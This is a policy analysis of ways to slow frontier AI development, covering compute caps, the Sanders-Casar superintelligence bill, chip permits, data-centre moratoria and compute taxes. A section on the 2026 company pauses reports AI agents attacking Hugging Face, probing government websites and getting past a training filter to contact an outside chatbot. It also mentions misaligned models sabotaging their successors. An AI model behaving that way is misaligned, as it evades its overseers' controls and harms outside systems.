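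Approval can also help a company find customers. Most government agencies cannot test an advanced model themselves, so Tillipman expects them to trust one that has passed through a central evaluation. She gives the example of federal rules that required technology suppliers to document that people with disabilities could use their products. Other large buyers soon asked for the same documents. An AI licence could open markets in a similar way if officials had to meet their deadlines and could not withdraw an approval without new evidence.

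## Capping the compute used for training and research

A cap sets one limit for everyone, whereas a licensing regulator judges each project separately. A cap therefore leaves officials less room for favouritism, but it also stops projects that would have been safe. The American debate about caps grew in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that AI systems would soon take over AI research, and asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that the letter does not justify its claims in detail and that many different policies would fit its request.

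A government could limit the compute in a single training run, the compute a company uses for research, the share of its chips it may devote to research, or the work a chip can do without a permit.

### A ceiling on each training run

The simplest cap limits the total FLOP used to train one model, and the developer has to stop training when it reaches the limit. Officials could check compliance the same way they would for a compute threshold.

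A cap on compute per model has to define "one model". Otherwise a developer could save its model at the limit, call the copy a new project and keep training. Officials would have to count the compute from every later stage of training toward the cap, including training by another company that acquires the model. Developers could still use distillation to get around the cap, as they can with compute thresholds.

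A ceiling on each run also leaves the chips free for other work. A company with 290,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Under a ceiling of 10^26, it could complete a smaller run every ten days and use the results to improve its methods. If its clusters kept growing fivefold a year, after three years it could start a run 125 times larger as soon as the government lifted the ceiling. This stored potential is called an overhang. A government could reduce the jump by raising the ceiling in steps.

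The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wants to close these gaps with a much broader international agreement. *The Closing Window*, by MIRI's Peter Barnett, summarises the plan. Governments would ban training above a compute threshold and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites, and use hardware monitors to detect forbidden training or tampering. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes it easier to train a model across scattered sites. Each country would let others verify its compliance.

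People could still use existing AI models under this plan. Barnett focuses on training because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The restrictions on research would be the most intrusive part, since officials might have to track researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months, because better algorithms would otherwise allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute than the threshold.

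### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development above 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's threshold. A cluster of 29,000 H100s could perform that many operations in ten days and would cost about $39 million to rent for that time. The pause would therefore affect models far smaller than today's largest.

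The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by writing the rules slowly, while one that liked AI could end it early with weak rules. Licensing would then replace the pause, since companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

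The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that someone could easily modify to reach human performance would count too. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it more narrowly, as AI that exceeds people in most domains. The difference matters because a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks.

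People who broke or tried to evade the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Prosecutors might hesitate to dissolve a large employer over one training run that exceeded the limit by 10%, and smaller penalties might be easier to use.

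Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A limit on training runs would not by itself prevent self-improvement of this kind, since AI systems can do research through inference.

The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if they won Congress. Unless Congress passes the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto it. In September he promised the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

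### A ceiling on research compute

A broader cap would cover all the compute a company uses to develop AI, including experiments, failed training runs and AI agents that write research code. The company's scheduling software already records which job each chip is doing. Auditors could add up the chip-hours every quarter, adjusting for chip speed, and check a sample of jobs. A company that reached its limit would have to wait until the next quarter to use more compute for AI development.

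One design combines a hard cap on total research compute with a progressive tax on compute used below the cap. The tax makes companies drop their least valuable experiments first, and officials can change the rate as they learn more. A separate limit on the compute used in each training run is a backup in case a company hides some of its research.

Suppose a company plans to use 80 million chip-hours in a quarter, at $5.60 each, under a hard cap of 100 million. The first 20 million are tax-free, the next 30 million carry a tax of half the rental price, and the rest carry a tax of twice the rental price. The company would pay $448 million for the chips and $420 million in tax. Its last chip-hour would cost $16.80, three times the normal price. A rich company might still pay, especially if it expected to beat its rivals to a valuable product, so the design also needs the hard cap.

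Companies could avoid the limit by calling research something else. They could run experiments inside a customer product, or pay a university or foreign affiliate to do them. Some cases would be ambiguous even if everyone was honest. For example, an engineer might use the same AI assistant to fix the billing system and to design a training method. Companies would also save compute by running smaller experiments.

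AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests instead limiting how capable the models used for AI research can be. The nonprofit, known for its forecasts of rapid AI progress, would let companies use a model for this work only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 40% as long as the newest one can. If it doubles every four months, the figure is about 20%. The rule therefore becomes stricter as progress accelerates, and people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development should expect it to slow companies only slightly.

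The nine-month delay would also let the public use a new model before the company could use it for internal research, and would make it harder for a misaligned model to sabotage its successor. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, much as they would under a compute cap.

The layered design also includes a tax on deployment to slow the replacement of workers. Once models passed a set level of capability, companies would pay tax on the compute used to run them. If internal use were exempt, the tax could work against the goal of slowing research, because companies would have a reason to move chips from customers to their own researchers.

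### Moving compute to customers and safety research

AI Futures Project suggests a rule that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would keep most of their revenue, which might make them less hostile to the rule.

Auditors with the same access as senior employees would check the shares and make sure that developers were not using customers to do research for them. A developer could pay another company to generate training data with the developer's model and then buy the data back, or it could train on its records of customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would forbid both. It thinks interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might suffice to enforce the customer share if penalties were harsh enough.

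Safety research is harder to define, because an experiment that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too. AI Futures Project would avoid disputes over what counts by making companies publish the results and most of the code from research done with their safety compute, unless auditors approved an exception. A company that used this compute for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might then avoid working on the company's best models for fear of revealing how they work, which would make the research less relevant. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it only if the work seemed useful.

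A fixed percentage would also restrict capability research less as a company's total compute grew. Suppose a company now spends 60% of its compute on capability research. AI Futures Project assumes that the company's safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so the new rule would leave the equivalent of 10%, a sixfold cut. If the company's total compute then tripled every year, its capability research would return to the old amount in about 20 months. The government would have to keep raising the minimum shares or add an absolute ceiling. AI Futures Project proposes adjusting the shares according to tests of the companies' internal models.

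Requiring companies to use 100% of their computing power for outside customers would amount to a pause in training and research, since any chip without a customer would have to sit idle. Engineers could still make existing models more efficient to run, and companies might stockpile training data beforehand.

### Permits built into chips

Limits built into chips could reduce the need to trust company records. Each chip would count its operations and stop or slow down when it used up its allowance. To continue, it would need a new permit carrying the regulator's digital signature and the chip's serial number. The owner could load the permit as a file, so the chip would not need a permanent connection to the government.

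A permit for 10^21 operations would last a busy H100 about 29 days, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use 100,000 permits. The regulator could control total compute by deciding how many permits to issue. But the counter would not distinguish running a medical chatbot from training a model. To limit only training, the regulator would need a reliable way to check what each chip was doing, which is still unproven. Alternatively, it could limit how fast chips exchange data, because training usually needs much faster connections than inference.

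*The Closing Window* recommends a simpler condition, that new chips work only if their location can be verified. Barnett wants this function to be always on, because an owner who could disable it could move the chip undetected. Governments could then allow the chips to run only in a listed set of monitored data centres.

Developers would have a strong reason to buy chips without these controls before the rule began. If total capacity tripled every year and every new chip needed a permit, the older chips would make up a third of capacity after one year and a ninth after two. But those chips could still do as much work as before, and a large enough stock could support a secret training run. Developers might also switch to less precise arithmetic if the counter counted every operation equally, or pay someone to break the lock.

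AI Futures Project mentions modifying existing data centres so that they can run models but not train them. If governments could not trust any of these methods, Barnett's last resort is to turn off or disconnect the chips and let foreign inspectors check, but that would also stop the medical chatbots running on them.

### Should a pause come first?

Sanders argues for pausing AI development rather than only slowing it, because a driver heading for a cliff should brake. His argument is strongest if the next generation of models could be dangerous and even slow progress would produce it before safety methods were ready. It is weaker if the danger is several years away, because a pause now would use up time and political support that might be more useful later.

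AI Futures Project treats a pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce better limits, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. It wants strong restrictions by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree on whether strong restrictions would do much good today, but all favour testing moderate restrictions now.

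IFP would wait for evidence that automated research poses severe risks. Under its if-then plan, officials would specify the dangerous research activities and set thresholds in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff towards customers, new applications or safety research. IFP argues that AI could still advance much faster than today under this plan. Its preparatory measures should meet five conditions:

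- They target only serious and irreversible harms.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They are worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless.
- They do not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They do not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The evidence for an approaching danger is mixed. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in capabilities. Waiting for a threshold makes sense if testers can recognise the danger before it arrives. Barnett doubts that they can, since nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do, and a government might learn only afterwards that it had waited too long.

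Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) puts more responsibility on the companies. According to ANI, his three steps are outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators could provide the evidence that IFP wants and serve as the auditors that AI Futures Project needs, but they would not by themselves limit anyone's compute.

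The choice between pausing and slowing depends largely on China. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up if American ones stopped. Catching up would take longer than the lead itself because Chinese companies would have no new American models to copy. If the lead is six months, this implies that China would progress at about half the usual American speed. If American companies slowed to half speed instead of stopping, the United States might therefore keep much of its lead, though probably not all of it, because Chinese companies would still have some new models to learn from.

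For longer delays, MIRI and AI Futures Project propose international agreements. AI Futures Project's essay *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. Under this plan, AI companies would have to reveal everything except their models' weights. The group would not ask for as much openness in a US-only scheme, partly because Chinese companies could use the published research.

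AI Futures Project would ideally replace compute limits with a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum. This would reward companies for using safer methods, even those that took more compute. In the group's example, each of three companies is allowed a risk of roughly 1% a month, assuming that careful regulation could reduce the total chance of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%.

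This method would be difficult to apply because it depends on small differences in estimated risk. If the companies' risks were independent, three companies at 1% a month each would reach a total of 40% in about 17 months. Keeping the same total over a 30-month transition would require a monthly limit of about 0.6% each. Assessors could not check such fine distinctions against past AI takeovers, because there have been none. AI Futures Project admits that companies would press assessors for favourable estimates, and that a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Compute limits are cruder but easier to apply equally.

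### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers six days later.

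Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It still released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, but did not commit to a date.

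These episodes show that a company can stop a category of training quickly and still serve customers. Given the August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, Sanders's office overstated its case on 3 September when it complained that AI companies had taken no "meaningful steps" to honour their promises to pause. But those pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work, so they probably had little effect on the overall pace of AI. Regulators can also learn little from them about evasion, because the companies chose the limits themselves and had their own safety reasons to respect them.

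### How governments could lose the option

If a government waits to impose a cap, the cap may no longer work. *The Closing Window* identifies fifteen ways this could happen and assesses how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Existing chips spread too widely to track; so does chip production | Someone defeats the monitoring |
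| Training threshold | Algorithms improve; new methods or heavy inference make the threshold irrelevant | Developers train across many small clusters; limits on research fail | None |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, releases one, or releases one that can operate by itself | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries | AI companies block restrictions; countries refuse inspections; governments do not punish violations |

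Training a dangerous model is hard to reverse because even a developer that had deleted its model could not prove to a rival country that every copy was gone. The weights of the best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and normal training leaves copies on many chips. Once a dangerous model had been trained, governments would have to monitor inference, possibly on small clusters, at much greater cost.

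Some of these problems make others worse. Better algorithms let developers train a given model on fewer chips, so untracked chips that a government could once ignore start to matter. Inspectors then have to monitor smaller clusters, which makes the scheme more intrusive and gives other countries more reason to refuse it.

Barnett wants governments to prepare now by tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing monitoring technology and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies. That would make inspections easier but strengthen a few companies that already dominate the market.

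These measures would cost much less than a pause and would keep some of the government's options open. But they would not stop algorithms from improving, so a government that tracked only chips would still find a cap harder to enforce each year.

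## Stopping or taxing new data centres

A cap on training limits what companies may do with their chips. Governments can also limit how much computing power companies can get, by refusing building permits or grid connections, taxing chips and electricity, or restricting chip production. These measures don't require officials to check whether chips are being used for research or to serve customers. But they also restrict computing unrelated to AI, and they let developers keep every chip they already own.

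Limits on supply also take time to work. Suppose capacity triples every year and a data centre takes 18 months to build. If a government stops issuing permits but lets builders finish what they have started, capacity could still grow about fivefold before it levels off. Once the government lifts the freeze, the next data centre would take another 18 months to open.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

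U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version (H.R. 9442) in June. The Senate bill would freeze work on any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack or cool its hardware with liquid, even if the site never runs AI.

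Twenty megawatts can power about 15,700 H100s, not counting cooling, and those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months. Two ordinary H100 servers in one rack draw just over 20 kilowatts, so most AI data centres of that size would meet the test. A large liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather forecasting would also meet it. Adjacent or connected sites under common control count as one. A company might still spread 19-megawatt buildings across several towns, and a court would then have to decide what "at scale" means.

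The bill would stop construction already under way, so it would act much faster than a freeze on permits. It would also stop upgrades to existing sites. Without that rule, an owner could double a site's computing power by installing chips that do twice as much work per watt. But the bill does not distinguish upgrades from repairs, and replacing broken chips with the current model would probably be both.

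The freeze would last until Congress expressly ended it with laws that met a list of conditions. Those laws would have to require the government to approve AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. No law could guarantee all of this, but Congress could repeal the freeze without meeting the conditions. If it did nothing, construction would remain illegal indefinitely.

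From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would also have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The United States would not yet have such laws, and probably no other country would either, so the ban would apply to allies as well as China. The Energy Department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, but the bill sets no fine for illegal construction and only lets the department make future permits depend on compliance.

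The sponsors want to slow AI as well as protect communities. The bill's findings cite computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, along with executives' predictions of mass job losses. Sen. Bernie Sanders objected to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" making the decisions, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez added sexual deepfakes and surveillance by immigration officers to the list of harms. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill had little chance in either chamber when Sanders introduced it.

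Industry has objected mainly to state and local measures. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Jay Neveloff, a property lawyer, said that safety concerns can be dealt with without a moratorium and that any state standing in the way "will be left behind" (Coen, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Digital Realty, which operates data centres, expected the order to push investment out of New York (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026).

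That objection is strong against a freeze by a single state, but under a national freeze developers could only move abroad. The lost jobs may also be fewer than promised. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) notes that Oracle representatives predicted 1,000 long-term jobs at a campus in Abilene, Texas, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100.

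### How the Texas pause worked out

Texas is the best test so far of halting new data centres, because a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to be built there, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until they had audited every project in the queue. His reasons were affordable electricity, a reliable grid and enough water, according to *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (Texas Public Radio, 2026). The order also covered cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud storage (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). The order probably did not cover sites outside the main Texas grid or sites that generate all their own power.

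Developers and other large users had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of demand to the Texas grid, where record demand was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The state's chief utility regulator had already said that much of this new demand would never materialise. The consultancy Modo Energy counted about 25 gigawatts under construction, 4.6 permitted and 90 that developers had only announced or begun to study (Zeitlin, *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*). The pause therefore mostly delayed proposals, some of which were never serious.

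In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits. Campaigners soon noticed that some construction permits were still going through, and the agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, less than two months after Abbott's letter and before the grid operator, ERCOT, had published its findings. SpaceX then received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

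Construction continued. Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings at Abilene by September, and Kern cites an Epoch AI estimate that the last two came online around 1 November, in the middle of the pause.

Only 28 of 377 firms had replied to an earlier state survey on water and power, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. The audit got responses from 95% of projects because their grid connections depended on answering. But by 3 December only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December.

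Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to ban all new data centre approvals until the legislature protects residents. She takes office on 19 January, and the legislative session runs until May. *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, in Energy News Beat, reports that she does not think she can stop projects already approved. Investors still took the threat seriously, and Zeitlin notes that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell almost 19% in the days after the vote.

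Suppose Texas never approved another project, all its existing ones were cancelled and none moved elsewhere. If that cut national capacity by a quarter, and capacity triples every year, the country would fall about three months behind. The actual delay would be shorter, because the 25 gigawatts under construction look safe and developers would move some of the other projects elsewhere.

### The November ballot measures

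On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose tighter limits in 40 of them, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* in the National Law Review. Other counts are slightly higher, partly because trackers define a measure differently, but in all of them the only exception is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia had counted 47 decided measures for the whole of 2026, 46 of them wins for restriction.

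Several of the successful measures apply only above a set size, typically 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days, so Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates them by describing them as bans or complete halts. Byrne's *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (2026) reports that, in September, nine of the 38 measures then on Ballotpedia's list for the year were advisory. Others are severe, such as the Kansas measure described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which imposes a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water unless voters reverse it.

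Ohio had about half of the ballot measures, and 125 local moratoriums on data centres were already in place there before the vote (Rogelberg, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, 2026). People there told a local reporter that they worried about higher electricity bills, noise, pollution, heavy water use and secretive officials (WVXU, *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). Projects with permits will largely go ahead. Campaigners also want a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, but they had gathered only about 150,000 of the roughly 459,000 signatures they need (WVXU, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, 2026).

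Few of these reasons concern the speed of AI. A developer that builds its own power plant, recycles its water and pays for soundproofing could satisfy many opponents and still train any model it chooses. A coalition formed over electricity bills may therefore accept a settlement that does nothing to slow AI development. Still, these voters have given governments a political opportunity to act that warnings about superintelligence had not.

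### Taxing chips, tokens or electricity

A tax would let construction continue but make computing more expensive. The closest measures to this under discussion would remove existing tax breaks. Hochul wants to end New York's sales tax exemptions for large data centres, and some Texas legislators have proposed similar changes. Broader taxes could apply to chip-hours, to the tokens a model produces or to a data centre's electricity.

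The training run of 10^26 FLOP from earlier sections uses about 70 million chip-hours and 89 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and costs $390 million at $5.60 per chip-hour. By comparison, a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, because running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. At 10^14 useful FLOP per second, one chip would generate the answer in two seconds, at a cost of 0.31 cents. The table assumes that chip owners pass the whole tax on to their customers.

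| Tax | Added cost of the training run | Added cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per chip-hour | $70 million (18%) | 0.06 cents (18%) |
| $1 per million tokens produced | Nothing | 0.1 cents (32%) |
| 2 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1.8 million (0.5%) | 0.001 cents (0.5%) |

An electricity tax could pay for new power lines, but it would hardly discourage training, because chips cost much more than the power they use. To match the chip-hour tax, it would have to be about 79 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what American households pay for electricity.

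A token tax would push chips from customers towards research, as would a deployment tax that exempts internal use. The token tax would also fall hardest on small, cheap models. A tax of $1 per million tokens would raise a price of 20 cents per million to $1.20, six times as much, but would add only 5% to a price of $20. Developers could also reduce their tax by redefining their tokens so that each one held more text.

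Nobody knows how much less compute companies would use. If a 1% rise in price cuts use by about 1%, the chip-hour tax would reduce use by 15%. With capacity tripling every year, that is a delay of about eight weeks. If demand were half as sensitive to price, the delay would be about four weeks. A tax at a constant rate would lower the amount of compute once but wouldn't slow its growth after that, so a government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep raising the rate.

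Even that price rise might not appear at first. An H100 uses roughly ten cents' worth of electricity an hour, so an owner who can rent it out for $5.60 an hour will keep it running and pay the dollar of tax out of profit. Customers would pay more only later, after owners had bought fewer new chips.

A tax of $1 an hour on each chip would raise about $44 billion a year from five million chips running constantly. That could subsidise household electricity or help displaced workers, but a government that came to depend on the money would be reluctant to let the number of chips fall.

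### Limiting chip production

A production quota would limit the supply of chips directly and let the price rise. TSMC makes most of the leading chips in Taiwan, so the US government would find it easier to limit Nvidia's sales than TSMC's output. It would need to set the quota in computing performance, since Nvidia could otherwise sell the same number of faster chips. Buyers would pay more, and Nvidia would keep the extra profit unless the government auctioned the right to sell.

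A quota also works gradually. If the stock of chips has tripled over the past year, new chips make up two-thirds of it. Holding sales at last year's level would let the stock grow by another two-thirds in the next year and by 40% in the year after. After two years it would be 2.3 times today's size instead of nine times. This would slow growth substantially, but too late for a government worried about models developers will train next year.

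### Where the computing would go

Any of these limits would make existing clusters more valuable. According to National Law Review, the owners of working data centres would face less competition and might charge higher rents. The largest developers already have clusters or long contracts, so a freeze would hurt newcomers most.

Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of how companies would divide scarce compute between research and customers. A company racing to build the next model might ration its customers, while one short of cash might sell more compute at the higher price and do less research. If a company that spends 60% of its compute on research stopped serving customers altogether, its research compute would rise by only two-thirds, less than six months' growth at the old rate. A freeze that lasted for years would therefore slow research even if companies stopped serving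 customers, but a one-year freeze might barely slow it.

No one seems to have estimated how much building would move abroad, either. American companies could build in Canada or the Gulf, and Chinese companies have already rented restricted chips in South-East Asia. The export ban in S. 4214 is meant to prevent this, and would probably work better than a construction freeze alone because so many data centres depend on Nvidia. The ban would not affect chips already overseas. American chipmakers would also lose most of their foreign AI customers. Those customers would have a strong reason to buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips American officials would find much harder to track.

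## Public compute, subsidies and faster permits

While Texas and New York were delaying data centres in 2026, several national governments were paying for more computing power or trying to get it built sooner. Free time on a public supercomputer mostly helps university researchers and small companies, while faster permits mostly help companies that can already afford to build.

| Tool | Who gains most | How soon it adds computing power |
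|---|---|---|
| Free or discounted time on existing machines | Universities, start-ups, public bodies | Weeks to months, depending on the approval process |
| A new public supercomputer | The same groups | About two to four years |
| Guaranteed government purchases | Data centre builders, makers of new kinds of chip | 18 months or more after the contract |
| Faster permits and federal land | Cloud companies and frontier developers | Takes some months off a build of about two years |
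| Subsidies for chip factories | Chipmakers | Four years or more |

### Public machines beside private ones

OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, illustrates the scale of private clusters. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts it at about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and more than 200 megawatts in December 2025, and it has grown since.

American academics can apply for compute through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since January 2024. Agencies and companies lend it machines, data and models. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated that the first machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, though most also served other science. The time set aside for AI came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed, about 3% of a single training run of 10^26 FLOP, and researchers across the country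 had to share it. The pilot has since added more machines.

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which will run a single portal and train users. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the money cannot buy hardware. Even if it could, $7 million a year would keep only about 140 H100s running at $5.60 per chip-hour. In April senators reintroduced a bill that would establish NAIRR in law but would not guarantee it a budget. CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned that without new money from Congress, the NSF would have to fund NAIRR by taking money from other research.

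The Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads, is much larger. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and more than 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). But Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend more than a hundred times as much, about $670 billion, on computing clusters this year. A good part of the Genesis money pays for things other than chips. The NSF's share includes over $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

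Some of the Genesis Mission's money is not new, either. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argues that the Energy Department relabelled existing research budgets, and the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* confirms that most of the early awards came from the department's regular funds. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

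According to Lockwood, two of the mission's new machines, Lux and Equinox, are modest, with about 10,000 AI chips each. The Energy Department's supercomputers together draw about 230 megawatts, according to Myshatyn's *Genesis Mission* (2026). That is roughly as much power as Abilene used a year ago, and the supercomputers also have to run physics and nuclear weapons simulations.

Britain's AI Research Resource gives free computing time to researchers, small companies and public bodies. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The government plans to spend over £1 billion to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. The next big step is a £750 million supercomputer that should open in early 2028 and reach 20 to 30 megawatts in the 2029–30 financial year, according to the *Expression of Interest*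 (2026) from DSIT, the department in charge. At full size it would draw at most about 15% of the power that Abilene drew in 2025.

The EU is aiming higher, with up to seven "AI gigafactories". EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, requires each to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful of the EU's existing AI centres, in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). If the comparison is with Germany's JUPITER, which has roughly 24,000 chips, the minimum would be about 70,000 to 100,000, close to Abilene's total in 2025. In November EuroHPC JU moved one of its two bid deadlines to February 2027 because some countries had not finished approving their share of the money. The winners then have 18 months to start operating, so those sites will probably not open before the second half of 2028. If private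 capacity keeps tripling every year, it will be about seven times today's by then.

### Who got the chips and what they did with them

India's government pays part of the bill when approved users rent chips from private cloud companies. A minister told parliament in March that the scheme offered 38,231 chips at around ₹65 an hour (about 70 US cents), according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). According to veda.ng, a personal website that checks such claims against official documents, this price applied to entry-level chips, and an H100 cost ₹153 an hour on demand. The programme had received about ₹4 billion of its planned ₹104 billion by February, according to the same site.

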